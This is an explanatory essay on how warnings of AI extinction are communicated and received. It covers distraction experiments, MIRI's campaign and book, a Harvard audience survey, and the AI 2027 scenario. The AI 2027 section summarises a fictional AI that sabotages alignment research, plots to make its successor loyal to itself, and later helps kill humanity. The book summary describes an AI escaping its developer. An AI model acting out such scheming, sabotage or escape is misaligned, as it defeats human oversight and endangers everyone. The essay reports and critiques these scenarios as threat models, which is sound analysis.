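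The table shows how many points the extinction headlines added to the average rating. An asterisk marks an effect that was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. A dash means that the article gives no figure.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
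|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

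The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose a little.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had just read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, as the objection predicts. After adjustment, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger, and the June figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The experiments differed, though, in that the June participants were all American and each rated every statement, while each May participant rated only one of each kind.

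The June participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if they were picturing human extinction. The American voters Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed had thought existential risks would be much more damaging.

These results are good evidence that people who hear about extinction don't promptly stop caring about bias or job loss. Hoes described the result cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Participants answered just after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show what months of coverage would do. They also rated each risk separately, so they could be worried about all of them without having to choose among them.

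In a newspaper, a story about extinction may take the place of one about biased software, and readers then don't develop whatever concern the software story would have caused. The experiment could not detect this effect because its control group read nothing.

In a further criticism, El Louadi (2025) suggests in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that people come to accept present harms as an unavoidable part of averting an apocalypse. The ratings above would miss this effect, because somebody could rate job losses as very serious and still put up with them for that reason. El Louadi offers no measurements of the effect.

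### What regulators, funders and companies do

Unlike survey respondents, ministers and newspaper editors have to choose between problems. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the most careful case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms when such choices are made. In *AI going rogue?* they reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the economic, material or political conditions on which AI depends, such as access to chips or ownership of infrastructure. They argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so giving more to one possible future leaves less for another future or a present problem.

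Bareis and colleagues give examples of the influence they describe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction to the European Parliament. The center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable, and whose stated aim was to prevent catastrophes from models that did not yet exist. These examples show that talk of extinction reached powerful institutions, but not that the institutions dropped other issues because of it.

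Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they did. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group is not disinterested. But they set the objection out more precisely than most of its supporters have, as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; technology executives dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation; companies steer public discussion towards future risks; and political leaders aim their legislation at possible future AI.
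2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

The argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms depends on several claimed effects. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues know of no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

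Critics still argue, as they did in 2023, that talk of extinction is advertising for AI. Richard Seymour does so in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Yet Lennard, who raised the same suspicion, acknowledged that AI shares had fallen during the September warnings. The warnings therefore don't seem to have worked as a sales pitch that week, though a few days of share prices prove little.

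Branko Marcetic argues in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026) that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready. Warnings about extinction could add to this problem if people took them to describe current products, though campaigners usually mean systems that nobody has built yet.

**Executives in policy discussions.** Swoboda and colleagues agree that technology executives are prominent in policy discussions and that their lobbying for self-regulation could distract from present harms. They attribute this prominence to money and power that the executives would have had anyway. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, by playing down the risks.

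Critics reply that an AI company may benefit from choosing which risk to talk about. An essay in the science magazine Undark suggests that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat requires much less sacrifice than dealing with immediate harms. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends the accusation to safety organisations. Societies settled long ago how much risk they would tolerate from nuclear systems, but the paper argues that AI laboratories and safety groups have used speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race to push for their own tolerances for AI, without democratic deliberation. El Louadi adds that the largest firms can present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy law.

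This version of the objection is probably the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on public opinion changing. Its weakness is that many people who warn about extinction want stricter rules for these companies. SB 1047 counts against the idea that talk of extinction leads to lighter regulation, since it would have imposed new duties on the largest developers.

Swoboda and colleagues find little sign of a strategy in how companies talk about risk. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. That year, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd for a firm that wanted to advertise its dangers. The OpenAI example is not very convincing, though,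 because a company could willingly discuss extinction in general terms while keeping quiet about its own safety failures.

Legislation provides better evidence against the objection. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, partly because it overlooked the risks of smaller models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. The British summit at Bletchley Park did concentrate on extreme risks, but Swoboda and colleagues think this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming and not on habitat loss.

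Funding for groups that work on present harms also continued. In August 2023, a few months after the statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $0.57 million over five years.

Some legislators explicitly resisted the shift in attention that critics feared. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords concluded that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

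A critic can answer that this evidence shows only that governments did something about present harms. They might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction, and we can't tell from the laws they passed. Nobody seems to have measured how much of regulators' time, or of news coverage, shifted from present harms to extinction.

On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum, and that concern about one danger from AI can increase interest in the others. The dangers may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. Brauner and Chan made a related argument in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

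But the overlap is only partial, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about discrimination might sensibly prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about loss of control might think it useless. Their version of the argument also commits critics to more than they need to defend, since one of the four effects would be enough if it were large. Their conclusion that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported" mostly means that critics have not produced the evidence, which is weaker than finding that no distraction took place.

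### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the historian Matthew Connelly, then the centre's director, answered the *Nature* editorial within weeks. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) complained that the editors seemed to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once, "as though we had to stop walking to chew gum". They mainly accused *Nature* of ignoring a basic rule of risk management.

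The rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price later summed this up as "big bang, low bar". The reasoning is that some mistakes are worse than others. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain because missing a heart attack is so much worse than an unnecessary test. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. With extinction, wrongly ignoring the danger would be far worse than wrongly worrying about it, so Price puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside. Without claiming that AI will kill everybody, he argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the possibility with the certainty the rule requires.

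Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The night before, engineers had warned that cold weather might make the booster rockets' seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a stricter standard for a technology that might kill everyone, using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit. The 5% that the median AI researcher gave in the 2023 survey is half a million times higher.

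Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decision-makers often have to use rough expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. The second is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem when the probabilities are tiny, but the ones that experts give for AI are not tiny.

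The best answer to Price is that his rule shows that extinction deserves attention, but not how much. A regulator could assign a small team to extinction risk, spend the rest of its budget on fraud and discrimination, and still satisfy "big bang, low bar". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the 2023 statement, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, citing the continuing pandemic and the nuclear threat from Russia's war in Ukraine. Bareis and colleagues add that nobody can verify or falsify extinction scenarios, which makes it very hard to compare them with other risks by multiplying loss by probability.

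Price's rule also has little bearing on the effects of public talk, which were half of *Nature*'s complaint. A person could think extinction worth studying and still believe that chief executives' warnings about it mainly help their companies. Like PC Gamer, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued that industry leaders who believed the danger was close should stop, and added that they should hand everything over to national governments. Altman, Amodei and Musk called for much less than that in 2026, only a slowdown, and Lennard found even their call suspicious.

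## The full argument: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's campaign

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, worldwide. It called for this in a communications strategy published in May 2024, saying that nothing less would stop smarter-than-human AI from destroying humanity. It also decided to tell politicians and the public exactly why it wants a shutdown.

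### From research to communication

MIRI used to write mainly for people who might do technical research on alignment. Its last large research programme began in 2017, and at the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". After two years of looking for another plan, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time.

MIRI also thought there was less time left. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the majority predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) within ten years.

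The public was more receptive than MIRI had assumed. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. It was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

MIRI wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to than any other plan that it knew of. MIRI expects everybody to die by default, so it has little reason to save its reputation for later, which helps explain the risks it has taken with its tone.

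Some readers thought MIRI was giving up on research too early. One pointed out that physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The same reader said that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. Another, replying to MIRI on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could switch to outreach.

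### Why MIRI will not soften the message

In its 2024 strategy, MIRI fears that the compromises politicians make to build coalitions would leave any law meant to keep humanity alive too weak to work. It concludes that strong enough laws will pass only if policymakers understand that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

As a smaller step for now, MIRI asks governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to. MIRI still makes its full argument when it asks for this partial measure.

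MIRI gives three reasons for making the full argument. First, hardly anyone else is making it, because many organisations already take the diplomatic approach, and some of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say something milder in public. Second, audiences are tired of political messaging and can tell when somebody is manipulating them. Third, a worldwide halt is such a large demand that only the full argument could motivate it.

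The first of these supports having one blunt organisation. It would no longer be persuasive if the diplomatic groups followed MIRI's example, because nobody would be left to build the coalitions.

MIRI's communications manager, who wrote the strategy, had heard the usual advice that MIRI should stay well inside the Overton window and protect its credibility by never sounding weird. She replied that MIRI had considered this approach and rejected it. Officials might take the institute less seriously or stop inviting it for a while, she said, but it would keep its reputation for saying what it thinks.

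MIRI also protects its credibility by continuing to argue with technical audiences, because they will hold it to a high standard, and by looking for writers who use only valid arguments. MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* (2024) adds that the institute wants to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants "and no more", so it aims to avoid exaggeration as well as euphemism.

MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience. It addresses the general public as well, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. MIRI divides its material into "rock", which stays useful for years, and "wave", which follows the news. Somebody might hear about the risk on a talk show, look for a book or website about it, then follow MIRI on social media.

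The institute decided to start with a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for everything the book had to leave out. It left protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to other groups. It thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying abilities, it would be too late.

### Soares's case for courage

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) came out in June 2025, three months before the book. In it, Soares urged others, particularly people who work in AI policy, to be as blunt as MIRI. He argued that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful, but they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious and widely shared concern.

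He described a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, namely that superintelligence might wipe out humanity and that the process could start within three years.

Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. He objects to people who think the danger is large but tell others that it deserves attention even if the chance is tiny. Price's rule about improbable disasters could easily sound like that argument, although Price stresses that experts' estimates are not tiny. One commenter said the argument might backfire because people constantly hear that they should worry about some unlikely catastrophe and have learned to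 ignore such claims.

Soares's main political example is SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include strong enforcement provisions. One of them, a friend of his, concluded from the veto that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares concluded that the cautious message had failed, because national politicians treated AI as an ordinary industry and said that regulation would burden it and help China or entrench the largest firms. He also thought the caution looked suspicious, since people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. He conceded that he and his friend had each read the same events as support for what they already believed.

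His newer evidence was the response to advance copies of the book. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Almost everyone MIRI reached through a distant personal connection also reacted positively. But most cold emails to celebrities went unanswered, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would yet do so publicly.

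Soares disclosed these refusals, which makes his account more useful than a page of blurbs, but it is still weak evidence for his advice. A retired general who endorses a book risks much less than a senator who sponsors a bill, and nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison. One commenter also complained that people who want strong quotations for a cover are not trying to collect a representative sample.

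### Replies to the case for courage

Many who replied to Soares on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, share his concern about extinction, but several thought his approach would drive away allies. One argued that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and would have won over nobody, least of all the companies and investors who lobbied against it. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. They disagree partly about whether a defeated bill that is explicit about the danger is worth more than a mild one that might become law.

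The same commenter thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares credited blunt campaigners with some of the change, and said congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. A third participant, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, remembered fierce resistance to the word "extinction". He wrote that by 2025 honesty no longer met that resistance. If he is right, the drafter of SB 1047 may have been correct about 2023 and Soares about 2025.

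Another objection was that listeners may feel the speaker thinks they are idiots if he treats a claim they have never considered as obvious. Soares agreed that nobody should condescend, but he was worried about a different failure. When an official asks how bad things look, an expert torn between a 25% and a 90% chance of catastrophe may answer so hesitantly that the official misses what the expert is sure of, which is that the race to superintelligence is reckless.

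Someone whose estimate is nearer 25% may have reason to hesitate, though. One such commenter said he could not honestly declare that AI development should simply stop, because a badly designed halt could make things worse. He drew a comparison with the Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah's regime to end but did not foresee what would replace it.

MIRI drew a related criticism of overconfidence when it published its 2024 strategy. One critic thought that an AI takeover might well kill a billion people but would more likely than not leave some humans alive, and that reasonable allies would have to distance themselves from the claim that "everyone" dies. The communications manager replied that the exceptions to that claim were exotic, such as an AI storing brain scans to sell to aliens, and that explaining them was a poor use of "weirdness points". Another commenter pointed out that her strategy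 had rejected the advice to save such points.

Knowing that a few people might survive would hardly reassure most listeners. But MIRI left out this complication because of how it would sound, and the groups it criticises do much the same.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander found it a little convenient that each camp sincerely holds its position and also believes its own message is better public relations. MIRI thinks people are sick of cautious, focus-grouped language, while its more moderate critics think caution preserves access to industry, universities and government.

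The discussion under Soares's post also showed how candour can turn into hostility. One commenter argued that people who really believed in the danger should call AI developers evil and ostracise them. After others brought up Adolf Eichmann, an alignment researcher at OpenAI wrote that such comparisons made him not want to talk to the people making them, and that radicals often hurt the causes they support. Soares had not recommended any of this, and he called much of the argument a tangent.

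Some readers worried that a blunt warning leaves people without hope. A biomedicine graduate who had followed the subject since the 2023 statement wrote that ordinary people hear about the risk, realise they cannot influence it and lose interest. He suggested starting with jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, and raising extinction once people felt they were making progress. Psychologists have separate reasons to expect that reminders of death make people defensive.

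A PauseAI organiser answered that the group had tried this. He had once expected that people who joined for other reasons would later come to worry about extinction, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI shared its material in a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up, and its campaigns about copyright got little attention. He now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. One organisation's failures show that concern about present harms doesn't automatically lead to concern about extinction, but they don't show that the approach is hopeless, since the artists may simply have had no interest in PauseAI.

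### How the book makes the case

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. The title leaves out some of the conditions in their central claim. They write that if any group builds superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

The book is about 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience, according to Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025). Its first part explains why a superintelligence would probably want things that nobody intended. The book describes modern AI as "grown, not crafted", and compares training to evolution to show why an AI's goals could surprise its developers. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, but humans later invented sweeteners that provide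 none. Similarly, training might produce an AI that does what its developers reward until it has more options, and then pursues something else.

Readers then want to know how a computer program could kill them. MIRI usually answers with an analogy to chess, where you can be sure that the best program will beat you without being able to predict any of its moves. The point about prediction is fair, but it can leave a newcomer with nothing to picture. So the second part of the book tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and eventually wipes out humanity. The authors present this as one possible route to extinction.

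The third part argues for an international halt. When the book came out, MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's website, and its governance researchers later developed the draft into a fuller agreement. The online supplement answers objections at much greater length. Unlike the 22-word statement, the book specifies what the danger is supposed to be, how it might unfold and what its authors want governments to do.

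The book describes the default outcome as lethal but the situation as "not hopeless", because superintelligence does not exist yet and people can still prevent it. That may not reassure readers who have no influence over any government. On release day, MIRI gave readers something to do next by offering reading groups discussion questions, help with facilitation and possibly free copies.

### Sales and endorsements

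*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ranked seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction on the New York Times bestseller list of 5 October 2025, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. One reader of the post asked what the ranking meant, given how few Amazon reviews the book had.

MIRI's account of the launch doesn't include how many copies the book sold. Soares had asked supporters to order early to help it debut on the bestseller lists, so its position there partly reflects how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it. Being on the lists still helped, because shops and journalists pay attention to them.

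The authors appeared on CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and on popular podcasts including Ezra Klein's and Sam Harris's. MIRI (2025) reported that millions of people had viewed these interviews and other appearances. Many more people probably came across the argument this way than read the book, though the version they got was shorter.

MIRI listed endorsements of the book from the security expert Bruce Schneier, the biologist George Church, the economist and Nobel laureate Ben Bernanke, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon also praised it. Such endorsements can persuade people who would never listen to MIRI, though most of the endorsers have no special knowledge of how AI systems acquire goals.

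MIRI wrote that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income", and that the book's purpose was to raise an alarm. In December 2025 the institute ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million that included a $1.6 million matching grant. Donors gave just over $1.8 million, enough to secure the whole grant but well short of the target.

The clearest sign of political influence comes from Congress. Several members told MIRI that the book had affected their thinking, and the institute found its meetings with policymakers more productive than a year before. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in the chambers of Congress in January 2026. The previous summer, members had been willing to praise it only in private.

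MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. Its evidence so far came mainly from conversations, endorsements and press coverage. At the end of 2025, a year and a half after making candour central to its strategy, it was still looking for someone to measure which communications and arguments worked.

### What reviewers thought

MIRI described journalists' reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as polarised. On the favourable side, The New Yorker included it among the best books of the year so far, and the Guardian and the New Statesman both chose it as a book of the year. Penguin's page for the book quotes Max Tegmark calling it "the most important book of the decade". Tegmark runs the Future of Life Institute, so he already agreed with the book's main point.

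Hostile reviewers disliked both the manner and the argument. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared following the authors' tangents to being shut in a room with annoying students trying magic mushrooms for the first time. Williams (2026) began *Book review*, written for an environmental blog, by calling the title hyperbolic, more than a year after the authors had said in the book that they were not exaggerating. A title that attracts readers can also make people doubt the book before they open it, and those who never open it won't see the authors' denial.

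Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk was more damaging because she engaged with the book's reasoning. She found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with examples that didn't quite make sense and premises they never fully explained. She pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky had imagined hand-coded AI and seen little potential in the neural networks that now dominate the field, yet he kept the same conclusions after the technology changed completely. She also argued that growing AI rather than coding it by hand might make it safer, since today's leading systems learn from human writing and so absorb human values and ways of thinking.

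A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI. He wrote that any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard to give the right goals, and that growing it makes the problem worse. He added that the online supplement had answered the point about human writing before Collier raised it. That may be so, but few readers of a 60,000-word book will also read the supplement, so most won't see the answer.

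### The Harvard survey

Soares presented the argument for about 13 minutes at the Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments Kestin had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was Collier's point that language models trained on human data might understand human goals better. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

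Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of roughly 180 people present, 129 answered the first survey and 113 answered the second. They could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

For the main question, people estimated how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The average estimate, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average gives a better idea of how much the audience's views changed than the median, which rose 20 points only because the middle respondent moved from one range to the next.

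Most people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. The table groups them by how much they said they had previously heard about the subject, and omits one person who had heard nothing.

| Previous exposure | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
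| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved further. Six in ten of the people who had heard only a little raised their estimates, and none lowered them. We would expect this if the arguments themselves had an effect, since they would be new to these people and familiar to the rest. But newcomers may also hold their opinions less firmly and be easier for any confident speaker to persuade.

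None of the ten self-described experts moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections, such as the one about training on human data. That would be awkward for MIRI, which wants technical audiences to test its reasoning. But only two people moved, so the result could easily be due to chance.

People's average confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 points among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally mean that the event was persuasive, because an hour is not long to become well informed about a question on which experts disagree so widely.

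The survey had no control group, so any change in people's answers could have come from the argument, from answering the same question twice, or from wanting to agree with a speaker after listening for an hour. Anonymity probably reduced the social pressure to agree. Forty people answered only the first survey. If bored or unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results from people who answered both would overstate how much the argument persuaded the whole audience.

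The audience was also self-selected and unusually worried initially. The effect might be smaller in a sceptical audience, or larger in one where fewer people had already heard the argument. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an obvious interest in the outcome. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits in the paper. They did not survey the audience again, so nobody knows whether the newcomers still held their new opinions a month later or had acted on them.

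## Long documents: AI 2027 and the International AI Safety Report

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, uses much the same chess analogy as MIRI. But its five authors thought a story that stopped at "it would find a way to win" would lose much of its value, so they wrote out the events step by step, with dates.

The International AI Safety Report reviews in detail the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how people might prevent it. Unlike *AI 2027*, it doesn't tell a story, and it doesn't recommend any policy. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Report, also recommended *AI 2027* to readers. "Nobody has a crystal ball," he wrote, but a scenario can help people notice important questions.

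### The story in *AI 2027*

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 its system Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, so researchers make a week and a half's worth of progress every week. In February 2027 China steals the next system, Agent-2. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which codes better than any human. By September its 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

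Agent-4 goes wrong without anybody intending it. OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks. A small part of the training is meant to make it honest, but the process cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, except in a few areas where answers are easy to check. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed and to push AI research forward, and it treats its other instructions the way a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. It does not try to escape its data centre. It expects to design its own successor and plans to make that system loyal to itself instead of to the company.

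OpenBrain comes to suspect Agent-4 because its copies get better at some alignment research when random noise disrupts their thinking, as though they had been using their intelligence to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the system. The evidence is frightening but inconclusive, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind.

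Readers then choose between two endings. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most of the senior people in Washington. December 2027 is "probably the last month" in which humans could still have kept control of their future. Once there are enough robots for the AI to do without people, it releases a biological weapon that kills everybody.

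In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, brings in outside researchers and eventually builds a superintelligence that does what it is told. But a small group of executives and officials controls it, and the outcome is fairly good only because they mostly use that power well. AI 2027 does not recommend this path either.

Four research supplements to AI 2027 cover when AI will automate coding, how fast progress would be after that, what goals AIs might develop and how secure the companies are. Boxes in the main text address objections. One is about persuasion, because sceptics tend to stop listening when someone claims that a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything. AI 2027 avoids that claim and suggests that its plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

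### Why the authors chose a scenario

The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play through a crisis as a game, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible. The hopeful ending was harder to write, according to a note by the AI Futures Project, because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting position.

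*Our first project* explains that the AI Futures Project wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia". It compares this to how the US military games out a war over Taiwan. Working through the details makes people notice connections they had missed, and dated predictions let everyone check later who was right.

A list of risks would probably have left out some of these connections. A reader can accept that China might steal an AI model, that AI companies keep secrets and that an AI might deceive its developers, without seeing how each problem makes the others worse. In the scenario, the theft gives OpenBrain a reason not to slow down, and secrecy means few outsiders can object until very late. So when evidence of deception appears, it is too weak to stop a company that believes it is in a race.

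*AI 2027* says that its goal is accuracy and that it is not "a recommendation or exhortation". It also denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and the team says it hopes none of it happens. But the team also hoped to start a broad conversation, and it had a popular blogger rewrite the forecast, which would hardly have been necessary if accuracy were the only goal.

### Attacks on the forecast

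*This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column in The Star published the same week as AI 2027, described Kokotajlo as a researcher who had left OpenAI because he thought it was acting recklessly, and his co-author Eli Lifland as an accurate forecaster. The scenario's credibility depends heavily on their reputation as forecasters, and the date in its title made that reputation easy to attack.

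The title is also misleading, because 2027 was the authors' mode (the single most likely year), not their median (the date by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening). The median can be years later than the mode when some of the possible dates are far in the future. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved to 2028 before publication. The other authors' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the authors gave anything faster only about a one-in-five chance. In November 2025 the authors added a note about this to the top of the website "to prevent misunderstandings".

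Other critics criticized the mathematics. The forecast relied on a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, judged by how long the task takes a person. METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, had found that the horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, then every four months. At the faster rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the slower rate. AI 2027 also suggested that the doublings might speed up.

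In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that this last assumption largely determined the forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within 40 months, however capable AI is at the start. Titotal also pointed out that a curve on the website had not come from the model. The authors replaced the curve that December and acknowledged a mistake. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the time-horizon method "has huge weaknesses". They wrote that nobody knows what horizon would amount to automating all coding, and that people disagree strongly about whether the trend is accelerating.

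Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the plot underestimated how much AI would also help people defend themselves. He wanted individuals to have AI on their own devices that was loyal to them. In the discussion under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and that it would be too late if some small company worked it out in 2028. So a better forecast of dates would not settle their disagreement.

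### The dates move, and move back

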